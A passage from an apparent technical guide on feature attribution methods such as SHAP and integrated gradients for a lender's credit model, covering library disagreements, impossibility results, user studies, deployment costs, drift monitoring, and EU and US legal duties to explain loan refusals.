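| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 |

Many of these entries appear in more than one library. XTSC-Bench takes its methods from TSInterpret and its metrics from Quantus. Quantus, tsCaptum and TSInterpret reuse methods from Captum. After removing overlaps, Peter and colleagues counted 51 methods: 25 based on gradients, 16 that alter the input, 4 counterfactual methods and 6 others. Only 16 of the 51 were designed for time series.

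Only one method, DFT-LRP, can explain a prediction in terms of frequencies. The review shows why this matters with a network that distinguishes female from male speakers saying "nine". The important points were scattered across the peaks of the raw sound wave, but in the frequency version they were concentrated in the normal pitch range for each speaker, which a person can check.

The frameworks have 52 distinct metrics, of which 27 alter the input, 15 use a known right answer and 10 do neither. Two were designed for time series, another 44 are compatible with time series, and six work only on images. None was designed for explanations in terms of frequencies. Three frameworks include datasets for benchmarking, but only synthetic datasets come with known right answers, and good results on synthetic data may not carry over to real recordings.

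Peter and colleagues then tested whether the same method gives the same result in different frameworks. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms. The network classified 97% of the test cases correctly. Of the five methods available in more than one framework with comparable settings, saliency, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution gave identical explanations.

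Integrated gradients gave different attributions in different libraries. Peter and colleagues ran it in TSInterpret, which uses Captum's version, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit's, both with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. Across 443 test recordings, the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions averaged −0.14, with a median of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.11. It didn't exceed 0.5 for any recording.

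They also compared the 5% of points that each version ranked highest. The mean Jaccard index was 0.26, so the two lists shared roughly 40% of their points, compared with about 5% for two random lists. The versions therefore agreed on some of the most important points, even though their overall rankings were slightly opposed.

In the example shown in the review, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for. A network can classify recordings accurately without using this textbook pattern, so the match doesn't show that the Zennit version is correct. A better test would be whether each set of attributions adds up to the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline. For a given network, output and baseline, the integral has only one value, so a difference this large between the frameworks' results means at least one of them was computing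 something else. Gumpfer and Hannig, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop SIGN-XAI-2.

The only metric with independent implementations in two frameworks gave consistent results, but Peter and colleagues note that an earlier survey found large differences between implementations of metrics. They also acknowledge that five methods and one metric are too few to estimate how common such problems are. The result gives a lender good reason to rerun the software checks whenever it changes library, even if the method's name stays the same.

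### When two methods disagree

Explanations differ much more often between methods than between versions of one method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

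Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that both explanations include.
- *Rank agreement* counts only features that are also in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and sign.

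The other two compare the order of user-selected features, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting pairs in the same order.

For the refused applicant, SHAP gives +0.15 for salary and −0.25 for payment history. LIME's slopes, when only the nearest cases count, are 0.20 for salary and 0.60 for having no missed payment. Among the top two features, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 100%. Sign agreement is 50%, because the two methods give payment history opposite signs. The opposite signs are not an error, since the two numbers measure different things.

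Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models of criminal risk, credit risk, news topics and images. On the criminal risk data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The plain gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed with input × gradient, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This makes sense because the first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, while the second also takes the feature's value into account.

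Explanation methods disagreed more when there were more features. For news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 10% among the top 11 words. For images, the results depended on how the researchers divided the picture. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and smoothed gradients had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

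Some of these measures need a baseline. Two lists of five features chosen at random from seven share 3.6 features on average, so feature agreement of 71% on the criminal risk data would be no better than chance.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and input × gradient in 7%. They often gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory, how recent it was, or its popularity for tabular data. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which can favor the wrong explanation if the model is using something unexpected. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve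 them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Newer studies still find that explanation methods disagree. The five methods in the 2026 study of DeBERTa-v3 shared fewer than half of their top tokens. On the German Credit data, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found that Tree SHAP and LIME gave several middle and older age groups negative contributions to bad credit risk, while Kernel SHAP gave them contributions close to zero. Both SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, so the first things to compare are their background data and the number of samples. On a weather dataset, the three methods showed the same pattern with different strengths, so the amount of disagreement also depends on the problem.

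*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. This could spare users some confusion. But if a model has been trained to make two methods agree, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that either method is right.

### What attributions can't reveal about the model

When explanations disagree, the analyst at least knows to investigate. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a correctly calculated attribution can fail to answer the common question of how the output changes if a feature changes.

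Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose two models use salary as their only feature. Both give an applicant on £25,000 a score of 0.5 and have an average score of 0.4 over the background. By completeness, salary gets an attribution of +0.1 in both. But around £25,000, the first model's score could rise with salary while the second's falls, as long as their scores at other salaries keep both averages at 0.4. The +0.1 therefore doesn't show whether a higher salary would raise or lower this applicant's score.

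The general theorem concerns any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours of a model from the attribution alone. Let s be the rule's chance of correctly detecting the first behaviour and t its chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

s + t ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves s + t = 1, so no rule can guarantee beating a guess. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that the background includes values further away, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently in those two regions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly on them. The theorem also doesn't cover the yes/no features in the loan example.

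The theorem describes the worst case, which models trained on real data may not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to test whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all.

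Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data, probably because they are also based on small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments didn't include tree ensembles, so a lender using XGBoost should run its own test. It could slightly increase the salary in the data for 100 applicants and count how often the direction of the change in score matches the sign of salary's SHAP value.

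Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If a feature's effect can't change too abruptly, a few random queries near the applicant's value will probably reveal it. Suppose the output changes by no more than the feature does, and the analyst wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives five queries a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 queries, because effects may appear only in particular combinations. The guarantee doesn't cover XGBoost, whose output can jump, but one query still shows exactly how one specific change affects the output.

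*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on more complex functions. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. This supports the earlier advice to treat salary and contract as one feature when they are strongly correlated, but it doesn't remove the problem in the salary example, which has only one feature.

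SHAP values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, but using them to predict how the output would change if a feature changed is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial analysis in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that the corresponding entry requirements had no effect on the trial's overall result.

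### Whether people read explanations correctly

Data scientists can struggle with explanations too. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied a group of them using SHAP and InterpretML. According to Krishna and colleagues, the participants didn't understand the techniques well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. A transparent model or a correct chart therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision.

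The 2026 no-code study by Abarca and colleagues is more positive, but it measured task completion and participants' ratings instead. Besides the tasks on individual methods, participants had to compare permutation importance, partial dependence and Kernel SHAP, and 18 of the 20 managed it. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for the other qualities, including completeness and trust. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Seeing the three explanations together rather than one at a time made no clear difference.

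Abarca and colleagues report that explanations improved people's confidence in predicting the system's behaviour. However, every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. They also acknowledge that the trust questionnaire had questionable reliability. Novices usually have no way of knowing whether an explanation is accurate, so high accuracy ratings from them could be a warning sign as easily as a success.

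There is less evidence about the quality of decisions, and Abarca and colleagues describe earlier findings on trust and reliance as mixed. The hospital study by Baniecki and colleagues measured correct judgements, but it had no group without explanations.

A lender can run a more useful test on its own staff. It shows them real cases and asks questions it can check against the model, such as "Would this applicant be approved without the missed payment?" One group sees the explanation, and another sees only the application and the score. Detecting a difference as large as the added curve made in the hospital study, 52% against 64%, takes about 260 independent answers per group, and more if the same people answer many questions. The test should include cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that makes staff accept every prediction will look helpful when the model is right.

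### What to do when a check fails

The table assumes that the lender is trying to get the explanation right. But explanations can be manipulated, so an outside reviewer should repeat the important checks independently.

| Result | Likely reason | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attributions don't add up | Wrong unit, class or base value | Withhold the explanation until the total matches the score used for the decision |
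| The ranking changes between seeds | Too few samples, or features that are nearly tied | Add samples or use an exact method; if the order still changes, report a tie |
| The planted feature is missing or has the wrong value | Fault in the wrapper, background or library | Stop and run the same code on the loan example |
| Deletion does no better than a random order | Unrealistic replacement values, correlated features or an unfaithful explanation | Group correlated features and use realistic values; if it fails again, drop the attribution and report direct queries |
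| The explanation changes a lot but the score doesn't | Sampling noise or an unstable method | Add samples; if that doesn't help, report the range or choose another method |
| The explanation barely changes after the weights are randomised | It reflects the input more than the model | Don't use the method for this network |
| One method gives different results in two libraries | Different outputs, baselines or calculations | Match the settings, check both totals and test both libraries on a model with a known answer |
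| Two methods conflict because they measure different things | Different questions, such as distance from the mean and effect of a change | Use the one that answers the reader's question |
| Two methods conflict although they estimate the same quantity | Different background data or too few samples | Match the settings, then compare with an exact calculation on a small case |
| Evaluation metrics prefer different explanations | The metrics reward different qualities or depend on units | Use the metric chosen in advance, in one unit |
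| Staff draw the wrong conclusion | The explanation answers another question or is too complicated | Replace it with the result of a direct query and test again |
| The conflict remains after all of this | The evidence doesn't support one explanation | Don't give either version as the reason; have a person review the case and reconsider the transparent model |

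## Running the pipeline on a deployed model

Once the lender's explanations pass the checks, it has to produce explanations for real applicants. Suppose it scores 1,000 applications a day and refuses 750, the same share as in the loan example. It could compute an explanation with each prediction, on request, or in a batch every night. The choice depends partly on how long the computation takes.

### What the computing costs

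Take Kernel SHAP with 2,048 sampled sets of features per applicant, which is close to SHAP's default, and 100 background rows. Explaining 1,000 predictions then requires

1,000 × 2,048 × 100 = 204.8 million model evaluations

At a million evaluations a second, this takes about 205 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per applicant. A neural network that runs 10,000 evaluations a second would take 5.7 hours.

The lender can reduce the work in several ways:

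| Calculation for 1,000 applicants | Model evaluations | Time at a million a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel SHAP as above | 204.8 million | 205 s |
| The same, for the 750 refusals only | 153.6 million | 154 s |
| The same, for everybody, with 10 background rows | 20.5 million | 20 s |
| Permutation SHAP, 20 features, ten pairs of orders, 100 background rows | 42 million | 42 s |
| Rescoring each applicant after one change | 1,000 | 0.001 s |

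Cutting the background to 10 random rows is risky. In the loan example, the base value would have a standard error of about 0.095, almost as large as the 0.1 gap the attributions are supposed to explain. Choosing the rows works better. Four rows, one for each combination of salary and payment history, give exact results for the loan model. If the background contains only approved applicants, one row is enough, because they all have the same salary and payment values. Real applicants vary more, but the lender can still test whether a small, weighted background gives nearly the same attributions as a large one.

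For XGBoost, the tree algorithm saves far more work. Suppose the model has 100 trees with six levels of splits, so each tree has 127 nodes. Kernel SHAP's 204,800 evaluations for one applicant would pass through about 123 million splits. The interventional tree algorithm visits each node at most once per background row, for a total of at most 1.27 million visits, or about a hundredth of the work.

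GPUs help with very large jobs. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reports speeds up to 19 times those of a 40-core CPU system for SHAP values and up to 340 times for interaction values. The method explained 1.2 million rows a second on eight GPUs. A lender with 1,000 applications a day doesn't need this, but a reviewer computing interactions for millions of past loans might. The reviewer should first compare some GPU results with CPU results, because SHAP's maintainers had to correct its GPU code in May 2026 when the attributions for some multiclass XGBoost models didn't add up to the right total.

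Another option is to train a second model to predict the attributions. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to estimate all of a case's Shapley values in one pass. If training took an hour, the lender would recover that time after about 17,600 predictions, compared with running Kernel SHAP at the speed above. But the lender would have to retrain the network for every new version of the loan model, and the network's errors could be largest for unusual applicants. This approach makes sense for slow models with many users, provided the lender regularly checks a sample of the estimates against a slower method.

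### When to compute them

Computing an explanation with each prediction guarantees that the explanation uses the right model and data. It suits a website that shows reasons immediately. But a slow explanation delays the decision, and a crash in the explanation code can block it. The lender can avoid both problems by returning the decision first and queuing the explanation.

The lender is safer computing and storing an explanation with every refusal than computing explanations on request. An applicant may ask six months later, when the lender has replaced the model and upgraded the library and may be unable to reconstruct the reason. Waiting for requests would save only about two and a half minutes of computing a day. If one refused applicant in 20 asks, the lender needs about 38 explanations a day, which take 8 seconds with Kernel SHAP, compared with 154 seconds for all refusals.

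A nightly batch is the best default for this lender, as long as letters can go out the next day. It should explain every refusal, plus a random sample of approvals for monitoring. If a new model goes live in the afternoon, the batch has to match each application with the version that scored it. Anchors, interaction values and searches for influential records can wait until somebody needs them.

*An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2024) proposes running explanation methods as a separate service. Data processing, models, explanation methods and evaluation run as separate small programs that call one another over a network. A coordination centre saves the configuration of every run so that a user can repeat the run or change one setting. Because the services are separate, a lender can upgrade its explanation code without changing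 the code that makes decisions. Both must still use the same preprocessing function, because separate copies could become inconsistent and produce the raw-salary error described earlier.

### What to store with each explanation

Each record should contain the attribution settings listed earlier, such as the output explained, the background data and the seed. The library version matters even with a fixed seed, because a new version may draw different samples from it. The record also needs:

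- the application as received, and the inputs after preprocessing
- the versions of the model, preprocessing code and approval threshold
- the versions of the explanation library's main dependencies
- the results, their standard errors and the outcome of the checks
- the decision, whether a person reviewed it, and the text sent to the applicant

The attributions take little space. Twenty per application take 160 bytes, so 1,000 applications a day add up to less than 60 megabytes a year. The background table needs storing only once per version.

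Background tables raise a privacy issue because they usually contain real applicants' data. If the lender later has to delete an applicant's data from a table, it can no longer exactly reproduce the explanations that used that table. It should therefore store the explanations as well as the instructions for computing them.

Patsou's (2024) thesis, *Dataflow Representation, Model Inspection and Explainability in ML Pipelines*, takes a more automatic approach. It extends MLInspect, a debugging tool that draws a data pipeline as a graph with one node per stage. The extended version saves the trained model in the graph, runs methods such as SHAP and LIME on it, and stores the results beside the model. A developer can then trace an odd attribution back through the preprocessing. Patsou demonstrates the tool with example pipelines and unit tests, so a lender would still have to test how it handles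 live traffic.

The lender should archive the model, background data and settings separately and rebuild the explainer from them, rather than archive the explainer object. SHAP's release notes list a fix in version 0.46.0 for loading saved XGBoost regression models and changes in version 0.49.0 to how explainers are saved and loaded. The lender should also keep a copy of the installed packages. A publishing error kept version 0.49.0 of SHAP from reaching users properly, and its developers replaced it with 0.49.1 the same day.

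### Testing a library upgrade

A regression test runs the old and new versions of the software on the same cases and compares the results. The lender needs the loan example, whose correct answers it knows, and perhaps 200 real applications, including some with missing values, rare categories and scores close to the threshold. For an exact method, the values should match apart from rounding. For a sampling method, the differences should be no larger than expected from the standard errors.

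The test needs to include several applicants at once. SHAP 0.43.0 changed the base values of some tree models from a one-column table to a plain list. In NumPy, adding a one-column table of 1,000 base values to a list of 1,000 attribution totals produces a table of a million numbers. With one applicant, the same mistake produces a single correct number, so the test would pass.

Checking the sum isn't enough either, so the lender has to compare each value with its stored counterpart. SHAP's developers added stored SHAP values to their own tests in version 0.52.0, but those tests don't cover the lender's model.

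When an upgrade changes the numbers, the lender has to find out which version was wrong. If it was the old one, the lender should recompute past explanations and look for applicants whose main reason has changed, since some of them may need a corrected notice.

### Monitoring attributions for drift

Lenders usually monitor inputs by comparing each feature's current values with those from training, while attribution monitoring compares the attributions. With the same model and background, attributions can change only if the inputs change, but they give more weight to features the model uses. A surge of applicants with temporary contracts would trigger an input alarm but leave the loan model's attributions unchanged.

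Attributions can also reveal changes in how features occur together. Suppose everybody with a salary above £20,000 now has a missed payment, and nobody else does. Every applicant then scores 0.3, and approvals fall from 25% to zero. A monitor that checks one column at a time would not detect the change, because half of applicants still earn more than £20,000 and half still have a missed payment.

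The mean absolute attributions for salary and payment history both stay at 0.2, so they don't show the change either. But the ordinary means, which keep the signs, fall from 0 to −0.05 for each feature. A chart of the average score would reveal the problem with less computation, though it wouldn't show which features were responsible.

Attribution monitoring is most useful after retraining. Suppose a new model uses the contract where the old one used salary:

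0.1 + 0.2P + 0.2N + 0.4PN

In the original population, the inputs, average score and approval rate stay the same, but the contract's mean absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.2 and salary's falls from 0.2 to 0. Without this check, the lender could start refusing people because of their contracts and see nothing unusual in its other charts.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a managed explanation service, monitors how features rank by attribution. It adds up the features' original attributions, giving less weight to those lower in the current ranking, and divides the total by the same sum for the original ranking. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the service raises an alert if it is below 0.90. In the retrained loan model, payment history and the contract tie for first place. The score is 0.92 if payment history happens to be listed first, which raises no alert, and 0.69 if the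 contract is, which raises one. The lender should therefore monitor the size of each attribution as well as the order.

Sampling variation is one cause of false alarms. With a daily sample of 200 applicants, salary's average attribution has a standard error of about 0.015. If the lender monitors 20 features with 95% limits, it should expect one false alarm a day. Limits of three standard errors reduce that to about one every two and a half weeks, and would usually still detect the fall of 0.05.

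Updating the background can also cause an alarm. If the share of people without a missed payment in the background rises from 50% to 60%, the refused applicant's attribution for the missed payment goes from −0.25 to −0.30, although neither the application nor the model has changed. The lender should keep a fixed background for monitoring. Retraining can also shift attribution between correlated features, so it helps to monitor them as a group.

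Monitoring inputs and attributions doesn't reveal a change in repayment behaviour. If people with missed payments start repaying more reliably, the inputs and attributions stay the same, but the model becomes too strict. The lender can detect this only from the outcomes of later loans, and it has no outcomes for people it refused.

### Managed cloud services

A lender that already runs its model on a cloud platform may be able to use the platform's own explanation tools. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify offers a version of Kernel SHAP alongside its drift monitor. Microsoft offers the Responsible AI Toolbox dashboard in Azure Machine Learning. A comparison by Wang and colleagues lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients for Google's Vertex AI. These offerings change often, so the lender should check the provider's current documentation before signing a contract.

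With the service, the lender doesn't have to run its own servers, but it still has to choose the background, output and number of samples. It also needs to export the raw attributions and find out which software version produced them. Without these, it can't run the checks or keep adequate records. The lender can quickly test the service by running the small loan model through it.

Ready-made AI services, such as an image classifier that a customer can only query, are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues train surrogate image models to approximate these services and use the surrogates to find the important regions of an image. They then send masked images to the real service and measure the relative change in its prediction. This last step is valuable because it tests the surrogate's explanation on the service itself. But relative changes are hard to compare across cases. In the loan example,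 replacing payment history with background values moves the refused applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.6 and an approved applicant's from 0.9 to 0.6. Both scores move by 0.3, but the relative changes are 100% and 33%.

### How organisations use explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. They found that most deployed explanations were for the engineers who built the model, who used them for debugging, and that few reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

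Later evidence suggests that the methods have spread, at least in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of nearly 120 firms, found that about four-fifths of those using AI had some explanation method, most often feature importance or SHAP. Even so, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, compared with 34% that claimed complete understanding. One reason was that many had bought their models from other companies. The survey didn't measure how many customers received an explanation, and a process designed for a lender's developers may not produce one that an applicant can use.

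### Getting the result to the applicant

The simplest way to deliver an explanation is with a template. The lender writes and tests one sentence for each possible reason, and the software fills in the facts. Templates are dull and can become clumsy when several features interact, but the lender can check every sentence before anybody receives it.

Language models can produce more flexible text. Paterakis and colleagues, for example, propose an assistant that would run the explanation tools and rewrite their output to suit the reader's expertise. In principle, a loan officer could ask it follow-up questions, and an applicant would get a short letter without technical terms.

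In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP values into short narratives. More than 90% of the members of the public they surveyed found the narratives convincing, but a false explanation can also be convincing. In *How good is my story?* (2024), Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens tested the accuracy of generated narratives by extracting their claims and comparing them with the underlying SHAP values, including the features' order and signs. They found hallucinations, meaning claims that the model had made up. Current language models are much stronger than those tested in 2024, so the study's error rates are probably out of date, but its method of checking is still useful.

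Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 1% of letters contain a mistake, a lender with 750 refusals a day sends seven or eight wrong letters daily. The refused applicant's record could easily lead to errors like these:

| Generated sentence | What is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| "Your income was too low." | Salary raised the score relative to the average applicant |
| "Your permanent contract helped you." | The model doesn't use the contract |
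| "Without the missed payment, your score would have been 0.25 higher." | It would have been 0.6 higher |

A program that compares features, signs and numbers with the record would catch the mistakes about income and the contract. It could miss the mistake about the missed payment, because 0.25 appears in the record as a Shapley value. For formal notices, the lender is better off with templates. If it uses a language model to translate or simplify the notices, it should check the meaning of each claim and use the template instead when the check fails.

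### Legal duties

The loan example uses pounds, so the lender may be in the UK. The rules described here apply if it lends to people in the EU or the United States. They affect both what the explanation must contain and when the lender must provide it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Act lists creditworthiness assessments among its high-risk uses, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article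 86*. A chart of SHAP values can't do this alone, because it doesn't show whether a member of staff reviewed the score or could have overruled it.

The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the start date as 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, but *Article 113* still sets 2 August 2026 as the general date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right formally applies now.

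However, under the same timetable, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to uses like credit scoring until 2 December 2027. One could therefore argue that no loan model is legally high-risk yet, and that nobody can use the right to an explanation until then. According to the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but don't mention the right to an explanation.

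A grace period also applies to the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). On the stricter reading of Article 86, applicants can already demand an explanation from a lender, even though the lender doesn't yet have to tell them it uses AI.

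The lender has little to gain from waiting for a court to settle this, because data protection law already gives people a similar right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

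For the refused applicant, this suggests rescoring the application without the missed payment. Sending them the formula 0.1 + 0.2H + 0.2N + 0.4HN would be accurate but wouldn't help them.

Because the data protection right already exists, Article 86 may have limited practical effect, according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. Article 86 can still add something where a person makes the final decision based on the model's output, since the data protection right concerns automated decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 must let people challenge the decision effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly describes explanations as often necessary before people can claim compensation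 or go to court. By that standard, the notice should identify the data behind the main reason, so the applicant can dispute it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, so a conditional Shapley value for the unused contract would be a bad basis for a reason. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

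The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a scored application. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or all applicants. Choosing between these groups is much like choosing the background data for SHAP. In the loan example, the missed payment is the only reason under both comparisons. In a real model, they could produce different lists, so the lender should choose one in advance.

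The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that these duties apply to complex algorithms, and that a lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

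### The refused applicant's record and notice

The record below adds some invented details to the loan example, including dates and a salary of £24,000.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Number 1042, scored on 5 October 2026 |
| Data received | Salary £24,000; missed payment in March 2026; permanent contract |
| Model inputs | H = 1, N = 0, P = 1 |
| Versions | Model 1, preprocessing 1, threshold 0.5 |
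| Result | Score 0.3; refused automatically, with no staff review |
| Output explained | The score itself, not log-odds |
| Method | Interventional Shapley values, exact; no seed needed |
| Compared with all applicants | Base 0.4; salary +0.15, missed payment −0.25, contract 0 |
| Compared with approved applicants | Base 0.9; salary 0, missed payment −0.6, contract 0 |
| Change that reverses the decision | No missed payment: score 0.9, approve |
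| Software | SHAP 0.52.0; full package list saved with the model |
| Checks | Both totals equal 0.3; the score matches the live system's log; a repeat run gives the same values |
| Reason given | Missed payment |
| Notice | Template 3, sent on 6 October 2026 |

The notice leaves out the Shapley values but includes the date of the missed payment, so the applicant can check it. A US version would also need the wording that Regulation B prescribes and, if the lender used a credit report, details of the agency that supplied it.

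> We have refused your loan application of 5 October 2026. A computer model gave your application a score of 0.3, and we approve applications that score 0.5 or more. No member of staff took part in this decision. The reason is a missed payment in March 2026 on your credit file. Without the missed payment, and with everything else the same, your score would have been 0.9 and we would have approved the loan. Your salary and type of contract did not count against you. If the missed payment is a mistake, you can send us evidence and we will score your application again. If it is correct, it may stay on your file for several years. We may also change our model before you next apply, so we can't promise the same result. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision, and you can tell us anything you think we should take into account.
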